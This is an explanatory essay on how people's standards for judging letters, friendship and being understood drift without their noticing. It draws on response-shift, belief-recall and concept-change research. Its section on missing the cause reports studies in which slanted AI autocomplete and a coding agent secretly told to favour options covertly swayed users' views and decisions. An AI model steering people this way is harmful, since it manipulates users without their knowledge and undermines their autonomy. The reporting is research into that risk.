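# Detecting slow changes in human standards that people cannot report themselves

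## What a standard is and how it can change

A standard is the rule a person applies, knowingly or not, when judging whether something is good enough or belongs to a category, such as whether an essay is good writing or a colleague counts as a friend. Standards can change over months or years without the person noticing. This now matters in practice for people who use AI systems daily for writing, advice or company, because what they read and whom they talk to may change what they expect of texts and of other people.

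Suppose a woman rates a letter from an old friend 7 out of 10. A year later, having forgotten her rating, she rereads the same letter and gives it a 5. If someone asks whether her taste has changed, she sincerely says no.

The 7 and the 5 are ratings. Her standard is the rule that turned the letter into a number. Nobody can observe that rule directly, so researchers have to infer it from ratings and other behavior. If the friend's next letter is worse, she will rate it lower even though her standard hasn't changed. And if his letters improve while she grows more demanding, her ratings may stay the same, so steady ratings don't prove that her standard is stable.

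A belief is something she would assert. She may go on asserting that good letters sound like the person who wrote them long after she has stopped giving letters credit for it. Her beliefs about the letter itself can also change her rating without changing her standard. If she has learned that her friend copied half of it from a book, she can mark it down to a 5 by the same rule that once gave it a 7. Her habits can change without changing her standard too. If she has started skimming, she will miss jokes, but she might still count the same letters as good after reading them properly.

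Skill, the ability to tell better letters from worse ones, is the easiest of these to confuse with a standard. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, separated the two in a model of how raters score examination essays. The model's response criteria describe how good an essay must seem before a rater awards each score, and its discrimination parameter describes how well the rater distinguishes essays of different quality. In Park's simulations, changes in raters' severity had little effect on how accurately the model sorted essays into their true categories, while changes in discrimination had more. This is roughly what one would expect, because a rater who only becomes harsher still ranks the essays in the same order.

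### Features, weights and cutpoints

A small model covers most of what follows. Let the woman perceive two features in a letter, each on a scale from 0 to 10: clarity, and personal voice, meaning how far the letter sounds like its writer. Each feature has a weight, which is how much it counts in her overall judgment, and the weights add up to 1. Perceived quality is the weighted sum:

perceived quality = (weight of clarity × clarity) + (weight of voice × voice)

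Her rating depends on where that sum falls among her cutpoints, the levels of perceived quality at which she moves from one rating to the next. A ten-point scale has nine cutpoints. In this example, her first-year cutpoints are at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, so she gives a 7 when the sum is between 6 and 7 and a 5 when it is between 4 and 5.

The friend's letter rambles but has a distinctive voice, so the rater gives it 3 for clarity and 9 for voice. In the first year, she weights clarity at 0.4 and voice at 0.6, which gives 1.2 + 5.4 = 6.6, and she rates the letter 7. That rating could fall to 5 in three ways.

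In recalibration, the cutpoints move. If each rises by two points, a rating of 5 now covers sums from 6 to 7. She still perceives the letter at 6.6, but she now rates it 5 because her standard has become stricter.

In reprioritization, the weights change. If clarity now counts for 0.7 and voice for 0.3, the sum is 2.1 + 2.7 = 4.8, which is a 5 under the old cutpoints.

Reconceptualization changes which features belong to the concept. Suppose polish, meaning freedom from slips and loose ends, used to have no place in her idea of a good letter and now has a weight of 0.4. She divides the other 0.6 between clarity and voice in the old proportion, which gives them 0.24 and 0.36. The friend's letter is full of slips and scores 2 on polish, so the sum is 0.72 + 3.24 + 0.80 = 4.76, again a 5.

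Nobody could tell from this one letter which of the three had happened. A second letter helps, such as one that is clear and carefully edited but could have come from anybody, with scores of 9 for clarity, 3 for voice and 9 for polish.

| | Friend's letter: sum and rating | Impersonal letter: sum and rating |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 6.6, rated 7 | 5.4, rated 6 |
| After recalibration | 6.6, rated 5 | 5.4, rated 4 |
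| After reprioritization | 4.8, rated 5 | 7.2, rated 8 |
| After reconceptualization | 4.76, rated 5 | 6.84, rated 7 |

Recalibration lowers both letters' ratings by two points, so the friend's letter still rates higher. Reprioritization and reconceptualization each make her rate the impersonal letter higher. To tell these two changes apart, a researcher could ask her to rate two letters that differ only in polish. She would rate them the same as long as polish was not part of her concept.

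The model is a simplification, but its parts correspond to differences that researchers have found among real readers. On cutpoints, Eckes found in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* that raters for a test of German as a foreign language differed strongly in severity, while each was fairly consistent in overall ratings. On weights, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reports a study in which 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers disagreed, but the researchers found some common ground on general merit and five "schools of thought", which accounted for most of the systematic differences in grading standards. The model's two features are far fewer than real readers use. Participants in a study reported in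 *What We Really Value* named 89 kinds of criteria behind their judgments of students' writing, 22 of which concerned the context and had no direct relation to the text.

### Where the three kinds come from

The distinction began in research on organizations. Researchers often gave people a questionnaire before and after a planned intervention and compared the scores, which assumes that respondents use the scale the same way both times. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager questioned that assumption in 1976 and separated three kinds of change. Vanier (2021), in *Extant Definitions and Models of Response Shift*, reproduces their definitions. Alpha change is a real change in the thing measured, while the scale and the concept stay constant. Beta change means that the respondent has recalibrated some intervals of the scale. Gamma change means that the respondent has redefined the domain and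 takes a new view of what is relevant to it.

Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, give an example of beta change similar to the letter. A person rates some behavior 2 on one occasion and identical behavior 3 on the next, while understanding the question as before. If "peer leadership" has come to mean something else to the respondent in between, it is gamma change, and comparing the two scores is nearly meaningless. The table above shifts the whole scale evenly, but they point out that recalibration can also stretch the distances between scale points, so that a behavior once rated 4 now gets a 3 while ratings elsewhere on the scale barely move. The letter itself stays the same, which rules out alpha change in the thing judged.

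The term "response shift" came from education research in 1979. Howard and colleagues found that many people reported being more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although they and their therapists thought the course had helped them. Howard's explanation was that the course had taught people to recognize their own dogmatism, which changed the standard they judged themselves by as well as their behavior.

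Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, applied the idea to medicine, where patients with life-threatening illnesses were reporting a quality of life as good as before. They split gamma change in two, which produced the three types used today: recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) give an example of each in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. In recalibration, a man with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, learns what terrible pain is, and rates the same back pain 3. In reprioritization, a person left with lasting motor deficits after a car crash may come to value good relationships more than physical functioning when judging their quality of life. In reconceptualization, someone who has been through a depression may come to regard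 exhaustion, which they used to see as physical, as part of mental health.

The last two kinds may not separate cleanly. In the model, a feature outside the concept has a weight of zero, so reconceptualization is just a weight changing to or from zero. The two are also hard to separate in interviews with patients. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 interview studies and found that six explicitly linked reconceptualization with reprioritization. One of these, by Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues, compared how cancer patients arrived at the same questionnaire answers at two points in time. The comparison that patients measured themselves against had changed in 44 percent of cases, the way they combined good and bad experiences in 51 percent, and their understanding of what the question covered in 57 percent. Some of this must be ordinary fluctuation, since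 a person who answers twice in one week will not think of the same things both times. Still, the results suggest that real changes of standard will often combine more than one kind.

They are not always mixtures of all three, though. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 206 psychiatric outpatients before and after treatment and found reprioritization and reconceptualization in several items but no recalibration. The same kind of change can also run in opposite directions. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* (Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues, 2019) collects depression studies in which recalibration made adults in one trial look more depressed after treatment than they were, and made a group of adolescents look less depressed than they were.

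*Abandoning the language of "response shift"* (Ubel, Peeters and Smith, 2010) objects that the term lumps recalibration, a measurement error, together with true causes of change in quality of life. The objection is reasonable, because a patient who has come to care more about family and less about work may really be living better, while one who only uses the rating scale differently is not. Vanier and colleagues later narrowed the definition of response shift to the gap between the change measured by a questionnaire and the change in what it was meant to measure, with the three kinds as possible causes of that gap. Much of the dispute matters less when the standard is itself the object of study. Researchers have to remove the shift from the data to find out how a patient is doing, but the shift is what they need to detect if they want to know whether the woman's idea of a good letter has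 changed.

### Friendship and being understood

Health researchers mostly study standards that change after a diagnosis, an accident or a course of treatment. Vanier and colleagues also allow for a slower trigger, "experience accumulated with passage of time", and they assume that their model holds for anything people can evaluate in a self-report. The evidence for this assumption comes largely from studies of illness, but nothing in the arithmetic is specific to health or to letters.

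For friendship, the features might be loyalty, availability, candor and reciprocity, and the cutpoints might separate an acquaintance from a friend and a friend from a close friend. A man's standard might change after he spends a year confiding in a chatbot that answers within seconds at any hour. If he recalibrates, someone he used to count as a close friend is now just a friend, though the man sees the same qualities in him as before. If he reprioritizes, availability outweighs candor, and he values a friend who tells him the truth but takes two days to reply less than he used to, relative to one who is always around. If he reconceptualizes friendship, he drops reciprocity from the concept, so a friend no longer has to need things from him, and the chatbot may begin to count as a friend.

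Being understood works the same way. Its features include how accurately the other person grasps what one means, how patiently they listen and how much they remember. But a person judging whether her sister understands her has to rely on remembered episodes rather than a fixed text. Rapkin and Schwartz, who revised the 1999 theory in 2004, treat the choice of episodes as a separate step in reaching an answer, and count a change in that choice as a form of reprioritization. A woman who used to think of the night her sister sat up with her, and now thinks of the last few text messages, can reach a different verdict even though her sister hasn't changed.

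The weighted sum fits friendship less well than prose because it lets a high score on one feature make up for a low score on another, and most people would not let punctuality make up for betrayal. Adding a minimum for some features fixes this, so that someone below a certain level of loyalty is judged "not a friend" whatever the sum. This minimum is another cutpoint that can change.

### Why slow change is hard to see

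Even trained judges with a written scoring guide change how they score over time. Park calls raters' unintentional redefinition of their criteria over time "rater drift" and cites several cases. Lunz and Stahl found significant instability in severity in two of three grading periods. Myford found that judges of dramatic performances changed in severity within a month, regardless of their expertise, and Congdon and McQueen found that severity differed from day to day over seven days of scoring. Readers without a common guide vary far more. In the study by Diederich and colleagues, more than half of the variability in grades was random or came from individual readers' private preferences, and 94 percent of the papers each received at least seven of the nine possible grades.

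The woman's two-point shift, spread evenly over a year, comes to about 0.04 of a point a week. Her rating of the same letter might easily differ by a whole point between a good day and a bad one. Each weekly step is therefore smaller than the ordinary variation in her judgment, so neither she nor anyone watching her from week to week would notice her standard moving.

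## Why people's own accounts miss the change

When the woman rereads her friend's letter and gives it a 5, she is using the standard she has now, so her rating is good evidence of how she judges letters today, apart from day-to-day variation. It is harder for her to tell whether her taste has changed. She has to compare this year's standard with last year's, which she no longer has and must work out mostly from what she thinks now.

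A person can describe her present judgment accurately yet be wrong about how it has changed. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on attitudes and beliefs, which are easier to record than standards because people can state them.

### Rebuilding the past from the present

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) summarizes the psychologist Michael Ross's 1989 proposal that people recall their earlier attitudes in two steps. A person starts from what she thinks now. She then applies an implicit theory, an assumption she may never have put into words, about whether attitudes of that kind last or change. She concludes that she used to think roughly the same thing if she assumes they last, and something else if she assumes they change, so her memory of the old attitude is only as accurate as her assumption.

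In an experiment that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973, high school students gave their views on busing pupils to achieve racial integration, then discussed the subject in small groups with others who agreed with them. Each group also included someone secretly working for the researchers, who argued hard for the other side. The students tended to move toward that position. When they tried to recall their original views, their recollections were closer to their new views than to the ones they had first given. Ross explained this error by proposing that the students had assumed their views were stable. Other researchers have found similar errors in people's memories of their political opinions and of how satisfied they were with the person they were dating.

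In two experiments, with 128 and 117 students, Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same happens with beliefs about matters of fact. Early in a semester, students rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited back only those with strong views in either direction. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research, randomly assigned to support or oppose their view. They rated their belief again and handed in the sheet. On a new sheet, they then tried to circle the number they had given at the start of the semester.

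In the table, a low number means a strong belief, whichever side the student was on, and 5 means unsure.

| | Belief before | Belief after reading | Earlier belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text agreed | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text agreed | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

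In the first experiment, students who read a text they disagreed with changed their beliefs by 1.79 points on average. They thought they had changed by 0.44 points, about a quarter as much, judging by the gap between their new belief and the one they recalled. In the second experiment, the actual change was 1.74 points and the perceived change was again 0.44.

Ordinary forgetting can't explain all of this. The students who read an agreeable text had waited just as long, but in the first experiment their memories were off by 0.42 points, compared with 1.35 for the others. Because the texts were assigned at random, the extra 0.93 points must come from what the students read that day, about two months after they gave their original answer.

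Students who understood the text better, recognizing more of its sentences or listing more of its evidence, were no more accurate about their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people don't track changes in their beliefs as they happen, and use whatever comes to mind most easily when they try to recall an old belief. This explanation is compatible with Ross's, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

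If the woman's memory worked like this, it would move three-quarters of the way from her old rating to her new one. Having gone from 7 to 5, she would remember giving the letter a 5.5, and half a point is easy to dismiss as no change. The fraction may be different for letters, since the researchers chose spanking partly because most of their students had no children and were unlikely to be committed to a view. But the students had an actual answer to try to remember, whereas the woman has never stated her cutpoints or weights to anyone.

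### Missing the cause

People can also misjudge an influence they can see on their screen. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had slanted to one side.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw pro-testing phrases of about 24 words, generated by the language model GPT-3.5, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale,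 than those who wrote without help. This held even for the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment comes closer to measuring change in individuals, because the researchers recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with slanted suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward the model's, while the control group did not.

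Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterward, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, since similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

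The participants were answering questions about the assistant, though, and someone might know that her opinion had changed but credit her own reasoning for it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people miss the cause of a change than that they miss the change itself. They also measured only short-term effects on attitudes, so they don't show whether a half-point shift fades in a week or builds up over a year of daily use.

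Expertise may not help much either. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic with 50 people who had experience in causal inference. Playing the board of a fictional farming co-op, they analyzed data with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to decide whether to expand or end an advisory program. The task involved five decisions, and for each one the researchers had flipped a coin and secretly instructed the agent to favor the option that came up. Participants went along with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. When they had already settled on the other option, they switched in 60 percent of cases.

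When asked afterward how they had reached their decisions, 77 percent of participants gave the agent's reasoning, sometimes word for word, but only 15 percent named the agent as an influence. Some of the 77 percent may have found the argument convincing, and so described their reasons correctly but left out where they got them. That omission would still matter in research on standards, because someone who has picked up new criteria for good prose from an AI system could explain her judgments fluently and sincerely without giving an interviewer any hint that she used to judge by other criteria.

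### Standards that move without persuasion

A standard can also move without a text or an AI system arguing for anything, because the mix of things a person judges has changed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For about half the students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout the series. For the others, the share of blue dots began to fall after the first 200 and ended at 6 percent. By the last 200 dots, the second group was calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

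This is recalibration, because the cutpoint between "not blue" and "blue" had moved toward purple. When the researchers instead raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, the cutpoint moved toward blue.

The effect extended beyond color. In an experiment with 800 computer-generated faces, participants began to judge neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. In another, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. As unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected ambiguous ones more often.

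Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the shift by telling students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but it still occurred. In a further experiment with 91 students, the researchers told some of those who would see fewer blue dots to give the same answer if a dot came up again. They also offered part of that group a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. Compared with students given neither the instruction nor the bonus offer, the estimated shift was about 30 percent smaller among those given both, but larger among those given only the instruction.

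These experiments measured the students' verdicts but didn't establish whether the students noticed them changing. Students with a bonus at stake had a reason to correct any shift they could see, yet most of the shift remained. Something similar could happen to people who mostly read AI-edited text. As clumsy sentences become rare, plain ones may start to look clumsy. This is a conjecture, since nobody in these experiments judged prose.

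Levari narrowed the finding in 2022, reporting that the shift shrinks or disappears if the rare category also comes to include more extreme examples. This is what one would expect from range-frequency theory, a leading explanation that Albrecht and Spektor (2025) review in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. The theory holds that people judge an item by its place within the range of items they have recently seen and by its rank among them. When blue dots are rare, a purplish dot ranks among the bluest, so people are more likely to call it blue.

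Feedback probably matters too. "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer for the dots in the middle, so students could not learn from mistakes about them. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort items into two categories, giving it the right label for each item. It erred in the opposite direction from the students. When one category was rare, the network recognized only 61 percent of that category's members and hardly ever put anything else into it. They note that models built to minimize errors generally favor the common category. A result from one tiny network is weak evidence about people, but it fits the idea that categories widen when nobody corrects the person judging. A proofreader hears about the errors she missed, but people rarely get that kind of correction when they decide whether a letter is good or a colleague is a friend.

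It is also unclear how general the effect is. In 2022 Devine and colleagues had 419 young women judge whether pictured women's bodies were overweight. As the share of thin bodies rose from 50 to 94 percent, the participants became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect, although the estimated effect was in the same direction. This leaves the original result unconfirmed, but the replicators don't consider it strong evidence against the original claim, because the design they copied rarely showed the bodies for which judgments were most likely to change and so needed a larger sample than either team had calculated. Devine and colleagues also found the shift for women's bodies but not for men's, which is hard to explain if the shift is an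 automatic response to how common things are.

For slow changes in standards, the biggest unknown is how long the shift lasts. Albrecht and Spektor note that nobody knows whether it permanently restructures a category or disappears when the surroundings return to normal.

### The then-test

The then-test, used in health research, is meant to get around changes in patients' standards by asking them about the past. Patients fill in a questionnaire before treatment and again afterward. At the second session, they also fill it in a third time, rating how they were before treatment as they see it now (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023, *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*).

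Suppose a patient rates her fatigue 6 out of 10 before chemotherapy. Three months later she rates it 7, and says that, looking back, her fatigue before treatment was only a 3. She gave the 7 and the 3 by the same standard, so the four-point difference between them should be the real change in her fatigue. The 6 and the 3 describe the same state, so the three-point difference between them should be recalibration, a change in her standard.

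The then-test is ingenious, but it only works if she remembers how tired she was. If she reconstructs her earlier fatigue from her present fatigue, as the students did with their beliefs, the test can go wrong in either direction. Two made-up cases show how, and both assume the three-quarters pull toward the present found in the spanking experiments.

In the first case, a patient's standard stays the same and her fatigue actually rises from 4 to 7. If she remembered perfectly, she would rate her past fatigue 4, and the test would correctly show no recalibration. Because her memory is biased, she rates it 6.25, and the researcher concludes that her standard has shifted by 2.25 points and her fatigue has risen by only 0.75.

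In the second case, her fatigue rises just as much, but her standard also changes, and she now rates any given level of fatigue two points lower. She rates her present state 5. With a perfect memory, she would now rate her past state 2 instead of her original 4, which would reveal the two-point recalibration. With the biased memory, she rates it 4.25, so comparing it with her original rating shows almost no sign of the recalibration.

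Other assumptions about the past would produce different errors. A patient who is sure a treatment helped may remember her earlier condition as worse than it was.

These errors could easily be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies using various methods, and 130 of them detected some response shift. Median effects for recalibration were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). In Wolfe and Williams's first experiment, a single text shifted students' memories by nearly half a standard deviation, even when measured against the widest spread of ratings in that experiment.

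Researchers don't need the then-test for letters, because they can give the woman the same letter again. They can't do that with a friendship as it was last year, so it is tempting to ask people to look back on it, but their answers would depend heavily on memory.

### What people do notice

People notice some of their own changes. The students who read a text they disagreed with recognized about a quarter of the shift in their views, and a few of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment named the agent as an influence. The man whose renal colic changed how he rated his back pain can presumably say why, because he can point to the day it happened. Some heavy users of AI say that an essay is less in their own voice, but they can look at the essay, so this is closer to a judgment about the present than a memory. These cases suggest that people notice a change more easily when it is sudden or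 leaves something to inspect, which isn't true of a standard that moves by 0.04 of a point a week.

People may also be mistaken when they do report a change. Wolfe and Williams discuss experiments in which participants read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. When asked directly, participants tended to say that their views had become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after mostly did not show this. Someone who has read that AI is changing everybody's taste could report a change in her own just because she read it.

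*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI users watch for outward signs of gradual change, such as repeatedly rephrasing the same question or becoming steadily more certain. The paper presents a conceptual framework without data, so whether this method would work is an open question, but it at least does not rely on people's memory of what they used to think.

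Self-reports are still useful if the researcher does the comparing. The woman's 7 and her 5 are both self-reports, and both may be sound. If someone recorded the 7 at the time, the researcher can find the change by subtraction, whatever the woman remembers. Several other methods for detecting response shift work this way, by asking people at each wave what matters to them now.

Her account of what makes a letter good is also worth recording, because it may not match how she rates letters. She is also the best source on what happened to her during the year, such as when she began using an AI system to draft her own replies, even if she can't tell which of those events changed her taste. After she rates the letter again, a researcher can ask her to recall her earlier rating, as Wolfe and Williams did with their students. The difference between the rating she recalls and the earlier rating on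 record shows how much of the change she has missed.

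## Stating the suspected change so that data could refute it

Suppose the woman who marked her friend's letter down from 7 to 5 had spent the year drafting her own letters with an AI system. The claim that AI has changed her taste is too vague for any result to count against it. If she had rated the letter 9, someone could say that AI had taught her to value a human voice. If she had given it another 7, the change might still have been too small to show.

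A testable claim has to rule out some possible observations. Theories of preference change help because they predict different things about what a person will do next, and under one of them the person's tastes have not changed at all.

### Tastes that never change

Economists mostly treated preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists several reasons. Many economists thought preference change lay outside their subject, and many were convinced that preferences don't ultimately change and that modeling change would be mathematically counterproductive anyway.

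Stigler and Becker (1977) famously defended this view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, so that an economist who sees behavior change keeps looking for a change in prices or incomes.

In Stigler and Becker's account, prices include time and effort. People use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, such as the appreciation of music. Listening also builds up a person's ability to appreciate music, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Suppose a practiced listener gets as much from 20 minutes of a symphony as she once got from an hour. Appreciation now takes her a third as much time, which lowers its price. She therefore consumes more of it, as people do with most things that get cheaper, even though her tastes have not changed.

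Her listening time may rise or fall, depending on how strongly she responds to the lower price. With heroin, Stigler and Becker reverse the argument. Use reduces the capacity for euphoria, so a person whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its price takes more of the drug while getting less from it. Hours of use are therefore a poor guide to what people want. A man who spends more time with a chatbot each month could be getting more or less out of each hour.

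This theory predicts that after a year of AI use, the woman will send polished letters more often, because polishing now takes her a few seconds. It also predicts that she would send them less often if she had to polish them by hand again, and that young people will change their behavior more than old people, who already have skills suited to the old way of doing things and have fewer years to benefit from new skills.

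Her lower rating of the friend's letter is harder to explain, since the letter takes no more effort to read than it did before. Stigler and Becker could reply that a year of reading tidy prose has left her out of practice with rambling letters, so she gets less out of this one. In that case, her rating should return to 7 after she spends some weeks reading rambling letters.

An article in Mises Daily, an online economics publication, objects that Stigler and Becker have defined changes in taste out of existence by relabeling them as changes in consumption capital. The objection has some merit. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. But they had a similar complaint about explanations based on changing tastes, which they called "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis had got stuck. Anyone who suspects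 that a standard has changed should first check whether cost, effort or skill has changed.

### Properties that come to matter

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) presents a theory in which a person considers only some properties of the options at any one time, the "motivationally salient" ones. Her preferences can change, but the weighing relation by which she ranks combinations of these properties stays the same.

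In their example, someone ranks a sweet and healthy cake first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. If she stops thinking about health, she prefers the cake that is only sweet to the one that is only healthy. Her preference has reversed, although she still weighs sweetness against health as before whenever she thinks of both.

A year of watching an AI system correct her slips could make polish salient in the same way, which would be reconceptualization. But the theory also predicts that the change will come and go with the setting. She might rate the friend's letter 5 at her laptop, where she is used to seeing corrections, and 7 at the kitchen table. New information could hardly explain such switching because, as Dietrich and List point out, many changes that come from learning would be irreversible. They developed the same idea in *A Model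 of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), for changes that come from experience rather than from learning facts.

Dietrich and List also address the worry that their theory could explain almost anything, since a researcher who may decide afterward which properties were salient can fit any result. They show that a single restriction, made in advance, prevents this. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties can matter at once, a person can distinguish at most eight kinds of letter (2 × 2 × 2). A consistent ranking of nine letters without a tie would refute that version of the theory.

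For AI use, the most useful restriction is probably on what triggers the change, such as "seeing corrections makes polish matter". The theory then predicts where the lower rating will appear and where it won't. It also rules out some changes. If clarity and voice both mattered to her before and still do, and nothing else has become salient, a change in how she weighs them would be evidence against the theory.

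### Past exposure as the comparison level

In a third family of theories, the standard depends on what a person is used to. Under the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge each thing by how far it lies above or below the average of what they have experienced. If most of what the woman reads has become smoother, the average rises, so the same letter falls further below it.

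The best-known test of adaptation-level theory, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), compared the happiness of 22 major lottery winners with that of 22 other people. The winners were no happier and took significantly less pleasure in a series of mundane events, as the theory predicts if winning had raised their level of comparison. But the study compared different people, so it can't show that any winner's standard had moved. A chapter published by Replication Index (2026) adds that the theory fails to explain why some people find lasting happiness, such as couples who are happy together for 50 years.

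Rusbult (1980) describes a comparison level for personal relationships, based on a person's past relationships and those of similar people. By that account, a man who has never used a chatbot could come to expect more of his friends if people like him talk about how patient their chatbots are.

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, write the process as a formula. Their subject is satisfaction with AI systems, but the same arithmetic works for prose:

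new reference point = old reference point + rate × (current experience − old reference point)

Suppose the average quality of what the woman reads jumps from 5 to 7 and stays there. If her reference point closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each week, it reaches 6.86 after a year. At 1 percent a week, it reaches only 5.81. These rates are invented, and a researcher who doesn't commit to one in advance could fit almost any result. The formula predicts more firmly that most of the change should come early. At 5 percent a week, the reference point moves by 0.10 in the first week and by less than 0.01 in the last.

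*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) bases the reference point on what a person recently expected to get. An employee who receives a salary of $50,000 after expecting $60,000 feels a loss, even if she has never earned as much. In the model, overall value is the value of the thing itself, which doesn't depend on expectations, plus a sense of gain or loss relative to the reference point. The person feels gains and losses separately on each feature, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

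This complicates the test for reprioritization. At the woman's unchanged weights of 0.4 for clarity and 0.6 for voice, the friend's letter (3 for clarity, 9 for voice) is worth 6.6 and the impersonal one (9 and 3) is worth 5.4, before counting gains and losses relative to what she expects. If she has come to expect letters like the impersonal one, and losses count two and a half times as much as gains, the friend's letter brings a loss of 2.4 on clarity, which counts as 6.0, and a gain of 3.6 on voice. Its value falls to 6.6 − 6.0 + 3.6 = 4.2. The impersonal letter matches her expectations, so it stays at 5.4 and now ranks higher.

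Her ranking has reversed although her underlying weights have not. A reversal alone therefore doesn't establish that a person's underlying weights have changed. The researcher also needs to know what the person expected to read.

The theories differ most clearly in how the change would end. If consumption capital is the cause, the 7 should return as she practices reading rambling letters. If salience is the cause, the 7 should return as soon as she is in a setting where polish doesn't come to mind. An adaptation level would drift back as her reading changes, while a reference point based on expectations could adjust soon after she learns that the next letters will all be from old friends. If none of these brings back the 7, the case for a lasting change in her weights or cutpoints is much stronger.

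### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Researchers often infer what people want from what they choose. But a choice depends on both what a person values and what she believes about the options, so different combinations of values and beliefs can lead to the same choice. This is an identification problem, which means that several explanations fit the data and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

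Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski imagines proposers who either want as much as possible for themselves or care equally about both players' payoffs, and who hold one of three beliefs about how likely offers of different sizes are to be accepted. With $10 to divide, the best offers are:

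| Belief about the other player | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Even a tiny offer has a 50 percent chance, rising to certainty at $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| The chance rises from zero to certainty at $5, slowly at first | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| The chance rises evenly from zero to certainty at $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer $5, and two of those four are selfish. An even split doesn't reveal whether the proposer is fair.

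The same problem arises when the woman starts sending AI drafts instead of her own letters. She may care less about voice than she used to. Or she may care as much as ever but believe that the drafts now sound like her, or that her friends can't tell the difference.

Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can also lead to wrong conclusions about their values. In research on schooling, Manski showed that if young people ignore their own ability when estimating what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may mistakenly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

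Manski's remedy is to measure beliefs directly, as probabilities. A researcher could ask the woman how likely she thinks a friend would be to recognize a given draft as hers, from 0 to 100 percent. If her answer has risen from 20 to 80 over the year, her switch to AI drafts is weak evidence that her standard changed. If it has stayed at 20, a changed standard becomes more plausible, though she may just be saving time.

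### Rival explanations and how to test them

Asking her to judge a finished letter removes much of the uncertainty about what she is getting, but a lower rating or a new choice could still have several explanations other than a changed standard. We can test each one by observing something that would come out differently if her standard had changed.

| Rival explanation | If it accounts for the whole shift | If her standard has changed |
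|---|---|---|
| New beliefs about what AI can do | The rating recovers once she knows for certain that her friend wrote every word | The rating stays low |
| The options really got better or worse | New letters get different ratings, but the old letter still gets a 7 | The old letter gets a 5 |
| Habit | She returns to her old choice after trying both options with equal effort | She keeps to the new choice |
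| Mood | Ratings of unrelated things, such as photographs, fall too, and all recover within days or weeks | The fall is mostly in letters and lasts |
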